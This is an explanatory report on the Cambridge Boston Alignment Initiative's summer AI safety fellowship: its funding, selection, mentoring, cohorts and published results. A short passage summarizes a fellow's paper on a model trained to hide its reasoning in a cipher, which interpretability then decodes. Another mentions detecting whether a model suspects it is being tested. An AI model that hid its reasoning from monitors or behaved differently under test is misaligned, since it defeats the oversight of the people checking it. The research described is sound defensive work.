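# The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety

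## What is the fellowship, and who runs and pays for it?

The Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety is a full-time, paid, in-person research program in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit, has offered it each summer since 2025. Students and early-career researchers spend eight or nine weeks on a project in AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Each fellow works with a mentor, an established researcher who usually works outside CBAI, often at Harvard, MIT or Northeastern University. CBAI provides the stipend, housing, meals, computing and a desk near Harvard Square, and employs research managers who help fellows complete their projects.

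The "alignment" in CBAI's name refers to one part of AI safety, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The fellowship also covers law, policy and economics.

Most of the public record on the program consists of CBAI's own calls for applications and job advertisements, which are good evidence of what CBAI offered and planned but much weaker evidence of how many people attended.

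### From student groups to mentored research

Four people founded CBAI in late 2022. Its founding announcement gives only their first names, Kuhan, Trevor, Xander and Alexandra. They wanted more talented researchers to work on the risks of AI, and they thought undergraduates and graduate students could quickly start doing useful work. They believed the Boston area already had interested students but was short of office space, advanced courses, events and jobs.

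CBAI started by supporting students. It worked with two student groups, the Harvard AI Safety Team (now the AI Safety Student Team, or AISST) and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), and organized a winter bootcamp in machine learning using a curriculum from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization. MAIA describes itself as a club "for people worried about human extinction due to AI", puts its membership in the hundreds and calls CBAI its parent organization. In practice, CBAI is the fiscal sponsor of both groups, meaning it receives and administers money on their behalf, and it also gives them administrative help, according to the Manifund page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*.

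The student groups also use the word "fellowship", which can cause confusion. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* is separate from CBAI's summer program and a far lighter commitment. It is a course with a set curriculum, and its groups meet for two hours a week over lunch or dinner. AISST reports that it receives more than a hundred applicants in a typical semester and accepts about half.

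CBAI introduced mentored research gradually. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) made two early grants totaling $284,629 for bootcamps in Berkeley and Cambridge and a student research program at Harvard and MIT. The research program seems to be the fellowship's closest predecessor, though there is little public detail on how it worked. CBAI still runs a bootcamp, CAMBRIA, which is a compressed version of ARENA, a course in the engineering skills needed for alignment research. *CAMBRIA's 1st edition*, a participant's review, describes three weeks of pair programming for 20 people, ending with a final project that the reviewer found "a bit too compressed". Unlike the bootcamp, which teaches technique, the fellowship gives people about two months to work on a research question of their own.

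The founders have since stepped back from daily work. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists Kuhan Jeyapragasan as president and Trevor Levin as secretary in 2024, each working one unpaid hour a week. They are presumably the Kuhan and Trevor named in the founding announcement. CBAI's recent job advertisements mention a director of operations and "program leadership" without naming anyone. CBAI described its purpose in 2022 as supporting students, but its *Operations Associate* advertisement, from around August 2026, calls it a "nonprofit research organization" that produces its own research and speeds up other people's through fellowships.

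### The cohorts so far

CBAI has announced three cohorts, a cohort being all the fellows who take part in one run.

The first fellowship ran from June 23 to August 17, 2025. Its call, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety*, offered up to 15 places. CBAI then advertised a spring fellowship from February 2 to April 10, 2026, also with up to 15 places, and called it the "second iteration" of the program. The next fellowship was in summer 2026, from June 8 to August 10. The reported figure of 30 fellows for that summer comes from AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026* (2026), a third-party listing of CBAI's page that dates from late April, six weeks before the program began.

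All of these are numbers of places on offer. CBAI does not seem to have published a final headcount for any of the three cohorts. The figure of 30 is at least plausible, since it is twice 15 and CBAI had said in a job advertisement, *Research Manager, AI Safety*, that it would double the cohort. The advertisement also included plans to quadruple CBAI's team and to run fall, spring and summer cycles.

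CBAI planned a fall cycle, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have announced an autumn 2026 cohort or opened a call for 2027. It has been active in other ways. It was hiring in August, and FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, listed it as co-host of the *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop* on September 28. Applications for the spring 2026 fellowship closed on December 14, 2025, so a spring 2027 round on the same schedule should be open for applications by now. CBAI has either changed the schedule or dropped a cycle, but there is no public information showing which.

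### What fellows receive

The package grew between the two summers. The 2026 terms below come from *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety 2026 (Fully-funded)* (Ogar, 2026), an Opportunity Desk listing that repeats CBAI's call for applications.

| | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 8 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Stipend | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Housing | Provided, or up to $2,500 a month | Provided for fellows from outside Cambridge |
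| Meals | Daily lunch and dinner, snacks | Weekday lunch and dinner, snacks |
| Office | 24-hour access near Harvard Square | 24-hour access in Harvard Square |
| Compute | Offered, no amount given | Up to $10,000 per fellow |
| Extension | Not in the call | Up to 6 months of funding |

The weekly stipend rose less than the total, from $1,000 to about $1,110, because the program also got a week longer. Spring 2026 paid the least per week of the three, at $8,000 for ten weeks, or $800 a week.

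CBAI helps fellows with housing, which matters in a city as expensive as Cambridge. In 2025, fellows got either a room or an allowance. For 2026, CBAI promised a room to those who did not already live nearby. Of the listings, only the one on Granted AI, a grants database, specifies Harvard dormitories.

Compute is the computing power used for experiments on AI models. CBAI provides it as API credits, which pay for queries to commercial models, and as rented time on GPUs, the chips that train and run models. The $10,000 is a maximum. A fellow writing a policy paper might use almost none of it, but for someone training or probing models it could easily be worth more than the extra stipend.

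An extension is funding to continue a project after the main program ends. CBAI did not mention extensions in its 2025 call, but it says about half of that first cohort received one, for between one and four months. It then began offering extensions of up to four months to the spring fellows and up to six months to the summer fellows. The program can therefore last three or four times its advertised length for fellows who receive an extension. CBAI also offered the 2026 summer fellows help presenting their work at conferences and workshops.

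Some benefits depend on where the mentor works. In 2025, fellows on projects with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society or MIT's FutureTech research group could use offices at those universities as well as CBAI's own.

### The four tracks of 2026

CBAI divided the summer 2026 program into four subject areas, or tracks. In its spring call, CBAI had mentioned only technical and governance research, with one research manager for each, so it seems to have introduced the four tracks when the cohort grew.

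Technical AI safety is work on AI systems themselves to reduce catastrophic risks. CBAI's technical track includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an output, and robustness, the study of whether a system still behaves well when its inputs are strange or hostile. It also includes formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system has some property, something testing cannot do. The track also covers multi-agent safety (what goes wrong when several AI systems interact) and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check.

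The AI governance track covers regulation, policy frameworks, coordination between countries, and other ways a society might steer how companies develop and deploy AI.

Technical governance falls between those two. A typical subject is compute governance, which studies how governments can monitor or limit AI development through the supply of advanced chips. Others are standards and evaluations that test what a model can do and how dangerous that might be. The tracks overlap, so a project on evaluations could probably fit in the technical track as well.

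The last track, the economics of transformative AI, is the furthest from what people usually mean by AI safety. Its fellows study how advanced AI affects growth, productivity and the labor market, along with policy questions such as industrial strategy and the concentration of market power.

### Who pays

Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, lists a $350,000 grant to CBAI to support its 2025 Summer Research Fellowship.

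If CBAI filled all 15 places, the $350,000 comes to about $23,300 per fellow. Stipends would cost $120,000, and housing at the advertised maximum of $2,500 a month for two months would cost $75,000. That would leave $155,000, or roughly $10,300 per fellow, for meals, computing, staff, events and office space.

The $155,000 would pay for a fair amount of staff time. CBAI's 2026 advertisement for an operations associate offers $84,000 to $90,000 a year, so two months' salary for one such employee is about $15,000. Computing could cost far more. CBAI gave no ceiling for 2025, but 15 fellows each spending the 2026 maximum of $10,000 would use $150,000. Some of the money may also have gone to extensions. If seven fellows stayed on at the summer's rate of $4,000 a month, they would cost between $28,000 and $112,000, depending on how long they stayed. CBAI has not said what rate it paid for extensions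 or whether this grant covered them.

These estimates depend on their assumptions. With 12 fellows, the grant comes to $29,200 each, and local fellows may not have needed housing. CBAI may also have added its own money. According to Grantable, it spent $1.11 million in 2024 and ended the year with $1.36 million in assets. Some of those assets were probably set aside for the student groups, but they would have been enough to top up a summer program. The fellowship was a large step for CBAI, since the 2025 grant alone equals nearly a third of its 2024 spending.

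The 2026 cohorts must have cost a good deal more. If both were full, stipends alone would total $420,000 ($300,000 for 30 summer fellows and $120,000 for 15 spring fellows), which is more than the whole 2025 grant. No published grant appears to be earmarked for either cohort.

The likeliest payer is the same one as before, because CBAI has had essentially one major funder throughout its life. Tax filings hide this at first sight. Grantable counts $3.5 million in grants to CBAI over 2023 and 2024 from three sources: the Silicon Valley Community Foundation with $2.4 million, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund with $976,000 and Good Ventures with $152,000. The first of these looks like an independent backer, and the largest. But community foundations often pay out money on behalf of other donors, and the amounts here match Open Philanthropy's own grants to the dollar. The Silicon Valley foundation's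 2023 payment was $550,000, which is exactly what Open Philanthropy recommended for AI safety education and outreach at Harvard. Its 2024 payment was $1,849,420. That is the sum of three grants: $1,170,000 for the running costs of AISST and MAIA, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative AI Safety Field Building*; $612,470 from Open Philanthropy for MAIA's operations and office; and $66,950 from Open Philanthropy for a workshop for organizers of university groups. So all of the $3.5 million seems to trace back to a single grantmaker. It is also about equal to CBAI's entire reported revenue for the two years, $3.47 million. (The small excess is probably a matter of which year each side booked a payment in.)

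Besides the fellowship grant, Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* page lists $140,000 from Open Philanthropy in May 2025 for a conference on artificial general intelligence, run by AISST members with the Berkman Klein Center. The grants Open Philanthropy had announced up to that point total about $3.8 million. Roughly three quarters of that went to the student groups and to outreach at the two universities, and the fellowship's $350,000 is about 9 percent.

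If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, CBAI would have to replace most of its income. The student groups that send people toward AI safety research would lose their funding at the same time, including MAIA, which also names Coefficient Giving as its funder. CBAI also asks the public for donations, including through the fundraising page *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The available tax data stop at 2024, so it may have found other large donors since. Its assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about 15 months of spending at that year's rate, but much less at the rate implied by a cohort twice as large and a team four times as large.

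## How are fellows chosen, matched with mentors and supervised?

CBAI runs the fellowship and chooses the fellows together with the mentors. Ogar lists the four steps of the selection process that CBAI advertised for summer 2026. Applicants first fill in a general form and then have a 15-minute interview with CBAI. The mentor may then set a written question or a test task. Applicants for technical projects also go through a code screening, presumably to check that they can program well enough to run experiments. The last step is an interview with the mentor.

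A fifteen-minute conversation can show why someone is applying and whether they can talk sensibly about research, but not whether they can do it, so selection probably depends mostly on the form, the task and the mentor's interview.

CBAI's research managers also help select fellows. In its 2026 advertisement for the job, CBAI wanted them to review and interview candidates so that the cohort would have "strong epistemic standards", which roughly means that its members reason carefully and are honest about what they do not know. A fellow may therefore work with the person who interviewed them.

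The process has changed a little with each round.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | CBAI reviews the application | General form | General form |
| Step 2 | Online interview, 15–30 minutes | Mentor's question, test task or code screening, if any | Interview with CBAI, 15 minutes |
| Step 3 | Mentor's interview, task or follow-up questions | Interview with CBAI, 15 minutes | Mentor's question or test task, if any; code screening for technical applicants |
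| Step 4 | None | Interview with the mentor | Interview with the mentor |
| Time from deadline to start | 5 weeks | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |

The main difference from 2025 is that the mentor's interview was a separate step in both 2026 rounds. In the 2025 call, it was one of three options, so a mentor could apparently accept someone based on a task or a few written answers.

By summer, CBAI had also moved its own interview ahead of the mentor's test task, which came first in spring. CBAI gave no reason, but the new order seems to save everyone time. A test task can take an applicant hours, and a mentor has to read the result, whereas a call is short and spares some applicants the task. The time saved matters more with 30 places to fill than with 15.

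In 2025 and in spring 2026, CBAI reviewed applications as they arrived and urged people to apply early, so late applicants may have competed for fewer places. Three days before the spring deadline, someone asked under the announcement whether CBAI would extend it and was told there was a 95 percent chance. CBAI was also looking for more candidates through personal contacts, and offered a $100 gift card for referring a fellow.

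### Who may apply

For summer 2026, CBAI described its ideal candidates as undergraduates, master's and doctoral students, postdocs, and recent graduates who want to move into AI safety research. Applicants had to be at least 18. CBAI did not require a particular degree subject or earlier publications, although individual mentors could set a higher bar for their own projects.

At least one fellow came from well outside computer science. Catherine Simons, a CBAI research fellow, took a first degree in Russian and Eurasian studies and researched free expression at PEN America, a writers' organization, before starting a master's in computing at the University of Pennsylvania, according to a staff profile from MIT FutureTech. Simons works on a review of the measures organizations take to reduce the risks of AI. One case can't show how common such backgrounds are among fellows, but it does confirm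 that the broad eligibility rules are applied in practice.

The strictest rule is that fellows must have the right to work in the United States without CBAI sponsoring a visa. CBAI accepts Optional Practical Training (OPT) and Curricular Practical Training (CPT), which let international students at American universities take jobs related to their field of study. The university authorizes CPT as part of the student's course, while OPT requires an application to the federal government.

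So a student from India at Boston University can take part, but an equally good student at a university in India usually cannot unless they already have the right to work in the United States. The program is in person, so fellows cannot join from abroad. Even students who qualify may not get OPT approval in time, because the government can take weeks or months and the 2025 round left only five weeks between the deadline and the first day. Applicants that year could also easily miss the rule. A commenter under *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Summer Research Fellowship in AI Safety* pointed out that CBAI mentioned it only at the end of the application form. CBAI included it in the announcements for both 2026 rounds.

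### Matching fellows with mentors

The matching process is clearest from the spring 2026 round. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative directed applicants to profiles in which each mentor listed projects they wanted to pursue with fellows and the qualifications they sought. Applicants could read these before applying, and the mentor interviewed them before they got a place.

Admission under this system depends on fit with a particular mentor as well as on general merit. If four excellent machine learning students all want the same interpretability mentor, who has time for only one fellow, three of them will miss out. Meanwhile, someone with a less impressive record may get in because a governance mentor needed a person with legal training. A rejection is therefore weaker evidence about an applicant's ability than it would be if the program ranked everyone on a single list. The choice of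 mentor may also matter as much as anything else in the application.

Matching applicants with mentors before admission lets fellows start on a project that somebody already wants to supervise. The fellowship lasts nine weeks, and a fellow who spent the first three looking for a question and a supervisor would have little time left for the work. This arrangement disadvantages applicants whose own ideas do not interest any of the mentors. CBAI's calls for applications do not describe a way to join for someone who has a project and needs only money, a desk and a research manager.

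It is unclear whether the summer rounds used the same kind of profiles, because neither summer call mentions them in the versions that other people reposted. But the summer 2026 process included a question or task from a specific mentor, so CBAI must have begun matching applicants with possible mentors by the third step at the latest. Mentors also set tasks and questions in 2025. Summer matching probably worked much as it did in spring, whether or not applicants had the same profiles to read.

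In its calls for applications, CBAI does not state how many mentors a person can apply to work with, or whether it tries to find another mentor for a strong candidate whose first choice says no. It also does not state whether the mentor or CBAI makes the final decision.

### Who the mentors are

CBAI advertises its mentors by affiliation, and the list changed a good deal between the two summers.

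| | Named for summer 2025 | Named for summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern | Harvard, MIT, Northeastern, "Boston" (presumably Boston University) |
| Technology companies | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft | None |
| AI safety nonprofits | Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Redwood Research | None |
| Policy and auditing organizations | None | AVERI, Institute for Progress, RAND |

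AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, promotes independent audits of advanced AI systems. The Institute for Progress is a Washington think tank that works on science and technology policy, and RAND is a much older and larger policy research organization.

Only the three local universities appear in both years. Both lists are partial, since CBAI introduced the 2025 names with "including" and ended the 2026 list with "and others". The apparent shift from mentors at AI companies to mentors in policy may therefore not be real, though it would fit with the governance and economics tracks of 2026. CBAI's other announcements from around the same time give different names. The spring 2026 call mentions Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and a "Center for a New American Study", which is probably a slip for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington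 think tank. *CBAI is hiring Research Managers*, a recruitment post by Maite, CBAI's director of operations, gives Redwood, METR (a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do), Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as examples of where mentors work. Because the names change so much between announcements, Anthropic's absence from the summer 2026 list is weak evidence that its researchers had stopped mentoring.

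The names are also weak evidence of the organizations' involvement. A mentor "affiliated with" Harvard might be a professor, a postdoc or a visitor, and can agree to guide a fellow without Harvard taking part. An advertised mentor may have taken no fellow if nobody suitable applied. A list of each fellow's name, mentor and project would be more useful, but the calls could not include one because CBAI wrote them before it had picked anyone.

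The 2026 call also promised "extensive collaboration" with five research groups nearby:

- the Bau Lab at Northeastern, which studies the internal workings of neural networks
- the Tegmark Lab at MIT
- the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT
- FutureTech at MIT, which studies the economic and technical trends behind computing and AI
- the Science of Natural and Artificial Intelligence Group at Harvard

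CBAI listed this promise under networking, separately from mentorship, so it could mean anything from a joint project to a shared seminar. The outside evidence of a working relationship is strongest for FutureTech. CBAI had offered some fellows desks there in 2025, and FutureTech's website lists Simons as a contributor.

### Supervision during the program

Mentors give each fellow one to two hours a week, or 9 to 18 hours over the nine weeks of summer 2026. For a fellow working 40 hours a week, that is 2.5 to 5 percent of their working time. An hour or two a week is enough to discuss results and decide what to try next, but it leaves little time for finding a bug in the fellow's code or reading a full draft closely.

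Fellows with a local mentor may get more help than the figure suggests. In spring 2026, CBAI expected them to spend at least one day a week in their mentor's lab, where they could ask questions of doctoral students and postdocs working on similar problems. Fellows whose mentors live elsewhere do not have this. Some mentors do seem to come from out of town, because CBAI's *Fellowship Operations Associate*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists booking travel and accommodation for visiting speakers and mentors among the duties.

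CBAI also employs research managers. According to the 2026 advertisement, they often meet their fellows one-to-one and comment on the research as it develops. They help when a project gets stuck on background reading, data or experimental design. They also talk to the mentors, so that mentor and fellow agree on the project's goals.

According to the job advertisement, managers "won't set research directions or objectives", because these belong to the mentor and the fellow. But a manager who sees a fellow several times between meetings with the mentor, and who suggests how to redesign an experiment, will have some influence on the project's direction. CBAI lets managers become co-authors if they contribute enough and both the mentor and the fellow agree.

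The two managers CBAI advertised for spring 2026 would have had seven or eight fellows each in a full cohort. The job advertisement assigns 70 percent of a manager's time to research management, or about 28 hours in a 40-hour week. If the spring managers divided their time this way, each fellow's share was between three and four hours a week, including the time a manager spent reading drafts and writing to mentors. This is about twice what the most generous mentor offers. CBAI would have needed four managers to keep the same ratio for a summer cohort of 30. It was trying to hire more, but the number it had by June is not public.

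CBAI's descriptions of the managers' expertise vary. In its summer 2026 call, CBAI promised managers with research experience in interpretability, alignment science, and AI governance and policy. In the recruitment post, Maite suggested that the job could suit people moving into AI safety from teaching, research coordination or program management. In the longer advertisement, CBAI asks for people who have done substantial analytical work themselves, treats publications in AI safety as a bonus, and expects managers to give useful feedback on topics outside their own field. At least one manager is an active researcher in AI safety. On a personal web page, *mentorship*, Verdun lists the CBAI job alongside technical work with AISST, teaching at MAIA and mentoring for SPAR, a remote program that pairs junior researchers with mentors on AI safety projects.

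CBAI told candidates that it would measure a manager's success by what the fellows achieve, such as papers, jobs at leading labs and career progress. This gives managers a strong reason to help fellows. It may also lead them to favor projects that can produce a paper quickly and, because they help with selection, applicants who would have done well without the fellowship.

The summer 2026 call advertised weekly workshops and speaker events, some with researchers from leading labs, to help fellows explore different research directions. Job advertisements from the same year also list reading groups, poster days, short talks, cohort dinners and a weekly briefing on new developments in the field, which the research managers would write. Those advertisements described plans for staff CBAI wanted to hire, so some of the activities they list may not have happened in 2026.

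### Staying on after the program

Extensions do not seem to be automatic, since only about half of the first cohort received one. In its 2026 calls, CBAI limits extensions to six months for summer fellows, but does not explain how it chooses who gets one or whether the mentor has to stay involved.

Six extra months give a fellow time to rerun experiments, write a paper and respond to reviewers. The summer program ended on August 10, so anyone who received the full extension from that date would finish in February 2027. The extension would span the whole autumn term, so students would need to fit the research around their courses or take leave. International students would also need a work permit that covers the extra months.

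### What CBAI was still building

In late April 2026, about six weeks before the summer program began, CBAI was looking for someone to design much of the process described above. According to the job advertisement, *Research Program Associate, AI Safety*, the new employee would design systems for matching fellows with mentors, setting and tracking research goals, and helping fellows who get stuck. They would also improve the selection process, create an introduction for mentors that explained what CBAI expected of them, and set up ways for fellows and mentors to report problems early.

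CBAI had already run two rounds by then, so it must have had some way of doing most of these things, and the advertisement often describes improving what exists. Evaluation may be the exception. The advertisement asks for someone to "develop structured program evaluation frameworks" to assess fellows' progress and the program's effectiveness across cohorts, which suggests that CBAI had no settled method for comparing cohorts.

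Applications for the 2026 summer fellowship closed on April 12, and the new post was to start in May, when CBAI and the mentors were presumably well into choosing fellows. A new associate could still have improved the mentors' introduction or the handling of problems during the summer, but a redesigned matching system would have had to wait for a later cohort. The advertisement describes what CBAI intended, and there is no public account of which of these systems it built.

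## What have fellows produced, and where have they gone?

CBAI has published results only for its first cohort, from summer 2025. It reports them in a sentence or two within advertisements for later rounds and for staff, and the versions differ. The table compares CBAI's spring 2026 call for applications, its advertisement for a research manager, and the summer 2026 call that Ogar reposted.

| | Spring 2026 call | Research manager advertisement | Summer 2026 call |
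| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS | Fellows "accepted into" it | Spotlight paper at a workshop | Fellows "accepted into" it |
| ICLR | Fellows "accepted into" it | Accepted papers | Fellows "accepted into" it |
| Moves | Goodfire, Constellation | Goodfire, Redwood Research | Goodfire, Redwood |
| New research group | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Policy reports | Presented to policymakers in Washington | Not mentioned | Shared with policymakers in Washington |

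NeurIPS and ICLR are two of the largest machine learning conferences. Goodfire is an interpretability research company, and Constellation runs a shared office and research programs for AI safety in Berkeley, California. Redwood has worked out of that office, so both names may refer to the same fellow, or someone may have spent time at Constellation before taking a job at Redwood. CBAI has not explained the change. Its policy claim is also slightly weaker in the later call, since a fellow can share a report just by emailing it.

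CBAI names no fellow, paper, report or research group in any of these. Footnotes and staff pages are enough to identify two papers and the fellows who worked on them. The ICLR papers, the research group, the policy reports and the moves to Constellation and Redwood remain untraced.

### The spotlight paper and the move to Goodfire

The spotlight paper is *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, by Ching Fang and Samuel Marks (2025). Fang notes in a footnote that the work took place during a CBAI fellowship. Fang and Marks trained a model to write its reasoning in a simple cipher and recovered much of the meaning from the model's internal activity, though they warn that a code that arises naturally might be harder to read. Marks, who works at Anthropic, was presumably Fang's mentor, since CBAI had advertised Anthropic as one of the places its 2025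 mentors came from.

Fang started at CBAI in June 2025, and the NeurIPS workshop accepted the paper in September, at most six weeks after the program ended. Fang began a research fellowship at Goodfire that same month and became a full-time research scientist there in November.

A workshop spotlight is a distinction, but a smaller one than a paper at the main conference. Several reviewers assess each full-length paper submitted to the main conference, and the organizers reject most of them and publish the rest in the proceedings. A workshop is a shorter event on a narrower topic, held alongside the conference. Its organizers usually welcome short papers and early results, accept a larger share of submissions, and let authors publish a fuller version elsewhere. The main text of Fang and Marks's paper is four pages, while the main conference allows nine.

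Workshop organizers give the spotlight label to accepted papers they want to highlight, often with a brief talk. The NeurIPS schedule gave spotlight speakers at a 2024 interpretability workshop six minutes each. The main conference also calls a small share of its papers spotlights. CBAI stated in its job advertisement that the paper was at a workshop, but anyone who read only the fellowship calls could easily have assumed it was at the main conference.

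### The ICLR papers

The ICLR claim is hard to reconcile with the conference's schedule. CBAI made the claim in its spring 2026 call, which was online by December 11, 2025, when a reader asked about the deadline. ICLR announces its main decisions in January, so the 2025 decisions came out months before the fellowship began, and the 2026 decisions were still a month away.

CBAI may have been counting papers that fellows wrote before they arrived. Fang, for example, had already presented a paper at ICLR in 2024. CBAI may also have edited the call later or described a submission too generously. ICLR had announced its 2026 decisions by April 2026, when the summer call was circulating, so by then the claim could have referred to work from the fellowship. These possibilities can't be checked without the papers' titles.

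### The MIT paper on reducing AI risks

CBAI's announcements omit at least one paper clearly connected to the fellowship. The *Team* page for MIT FutureTech's AI Risk Initiative lists Sophia Lloyd George of Brown University as a CBAI summer fellow. Lloyd George is the second of seven authors on a December 2025 paper and gives CBAI as an affiliation there. CBAI had run only one summer fellowship by then, so Lloyd George must have been in the first cohort.

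*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) surveys proposed measures for making AI less risky, called mitigations. Governments, standards bodies and researchers have all published lists of these, but they use different terms and often mean different things by the same one. "Red teaming", for example, can refer to many ways of attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and there is little agreement on who should do it. The paper is an attempt to put the lists into one shared scheme.

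They started with a set of well-known documents, then checked their references and searched for other work by prominent authors. They settled on 13 documents from 2023 to 2025, including the International AI Safety Report and California's Senate Bill 1047, a proposed AI safety law. They copied every action in these documents that met their definition of a mitigation, meaning something that makes a risk less likely or less harmful. This produced 831 entries.

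To build the categories, the researchers first sorted the entries from four documents by hand. They tried several groupings, such as by who carries out the action or which risk it addresses. The best fit combined the stage of an AI system's life with whether the action targets the technology or the people around it. They then tested the categories on new documents and revised them where entries did not fit, repeating this process three times. The result has four categories and 23 subcategories.

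| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operational process | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | None |

The 16 leftovers include "avoiding hype" and "safety culture", which are hard to turn into specific actions. Only nine of the 831 entries are methods for aligning models, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a mitigation can be important even if few documents mention it. The counts also depend heavily on how long and detailed each document is. Two documents, from the US standards agency and the British government, supply 373 entries, 45 percent of the total.

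The authors also tried using language models to speed up the work. The models sometimes missed mitigations, invented them or merged separate ones, so people extracted the mitigations themselves. The models were more useful for suggesting categories, which a person then checked.

Saeri and colleagues call the scheme preliminary. They did not search the literature systematically or consult many outside experts, and they left out documents in other languages and measures for particular industries. They also warn that their categories may reproduce confusions in the documents, such as the unclear boundaries of "risk management". They did not assess how well any of the mitigations work or what they cost, which is the largest gap for anyone choosing between them.

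The project probably overlapped only partly with the fellowship. The authors used the third draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from March 2025, rather than the final version published on July 10. That suggests they had chosen their documents by the third week of the fellowship, and perhaps before it began. They were still writing in October, when they consulted one of the web pages they cite. Lloyd George may have joined a project that was already under way. That would be a sensible use of eight weeks, but it makes it harder to say how much of the paper would exist without CBAI.

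CBAI's connection with the group has continued. The staff profile for Simons, who is helping with the review at MIT FutureTech, does not give a cohort, so the review could be early work from a 2026 fellow. The team page also lists Will Fowler of Tufts as a CBAI research assistant, a job that may be separate from the fellowship.

### How complete is the record?

Even with both papers, the record covers a small part of the first cohort. Without a final headcount, readers can't calculate what share of fellows published or found a job in the field. The achievements CBAI lists could belong to most of the cohort or to about five people, since Fang accounts for two of them. CBAI also chose which achievements to mention in texts meant to attract applicants and staff, where a fellow whose experiment failed or who decided against a research career would not appear.

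CBAI says about half of the fellows received extensions, which would be seven or eight people if the program was full. This is the only figure that covers the whole cohort, but it is a poor measure of success. CBAI decides who gets the money, so the figure partly reflects its budget and its own opinion of the projects. Some of the most successful fellows may also not have wanted an extension, such as Fang, who was at Goodfire within weeks.

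Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative 2025 Summer Fellowship* states that the aim is for fellows to "produce meaningful research outputs" and take part in workshops and seminars. The funder published no target that would help judge the results. The two papers meet the research part of the aim for at least two fellows.

CBAI does not seem to have published any results for the spring or summer 2026 cohorts. No fellow or mentor appears to have given a public account of the fellowship, favorable or not. The lack of complaints is only slightly reassuring, because fellows may still need references from their mentors or hope for more funding.

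### Would fellows have done as well anyway?

Even a full list of fellows' papers and jobs would not show how much they would have achieved without the program. CBAI and its mentors select people who already seem likely to do good research, so many fellows would presumably have published something or found another program if CBAI had turned them down.

Fang's case shows how hard this is to judge. Before the fellowship, Fang had finished a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience at Columbia, worked as a machine learning intern at Apple, and become a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. In June 2025, the month the program started, Fang released a paper on the inner workings of transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Someone with that record could probably have found a job at an interpretability company without CBAI's help.

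On the other hand, much of Fang's earlier work was about the brain. The fellowship gave Fang a summer to work on a safety problem, apparently with a mentor from Anthropic, and the Goodfire position followed almost immediately. CBAI may have caused the move, sped it up or simply come before it. It is also unclear how far the move counts as a success for AI safety, because Fang's work at Goodfire uses interpretability to understand scientific models and guide discovery, which is less directly connected to safety than the fellowship project was.

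CBAI could better estimate the fellowship's effect by waiting a year or two, then comparing fellows with strong applicants who missed out only because the mentor they wanted had no room. This would remove much, but not all, of the difference in ability between the two groups.

The numbers would still be small. Suppose that 8 of 15 fellows published, compared with 4 of 15 similar applicants who did not get in. If the program made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time. CBAI would need to combine several cohorts to detect anything but a very large effect.

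It is also early to expect many publications or career moves. The summer 2026 fellows finished in August, and any who submitted a paper to ICLR this autumn will not get a decision until January 2027. Undergraduates and doctoral students can be years away from their first full-time job, so the list of career moves would likely be short even if the program works well.

That is a good reason to be patient about careers, but the first cohort finished more than fifteen months ago, and CBAI could already publish a basic list of fellows and their projects. ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* gives names and project titles for a similar program that ran the same summer.

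## How does it compare with other mentored AI safety fellowships?

The fellowship requires a larger commitment than the other programs CBAI runs or supports in Boston. Students can take AISST's introductory course alongside their classes, and the CAMBRIA bootcamp lasts three weeks, while the fellowship takes most of a summer.

A student could take the course and the bootcamp before the fellowship, but CBAI's calls do not require either. According to *Apply Now*, CBAI's spring 2026 call, fellows would share workspace and speaker events with AISST and MAIA. Some people continue elsewhere. *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, from ERA, a similar program in Cambridge, England, lists Nicholas Grabar, a former CAMBRIA teaching assistant. Grabar's project there was about detecting, from a model's internal activity, whether it suspects that someone is testing it.

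Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, also runs a summer program, KRANIUM, that gives undergraduates funding, room and board, and a mentor for a research project. It seems to be for Harvard students, since the list of participants includes each one's "concentration", Harvard's word for a major. An undergraduate who mainly wants to try research would get much the same from KRANIUM as from CBAI. But CBAI also takes graduate students and people from other universities, and its projects must relate to the risks of AI.

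### The main alternatives

The closest equivalents outside Boston are MATS, ERA and Pivotal. MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is by far the largest and is based mainly in Berkeley, with a second office in London. In summer 2025, it had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, while CBAI offered up to 15 places. ERA and London-based Pivotal are closer to CBAI's size.

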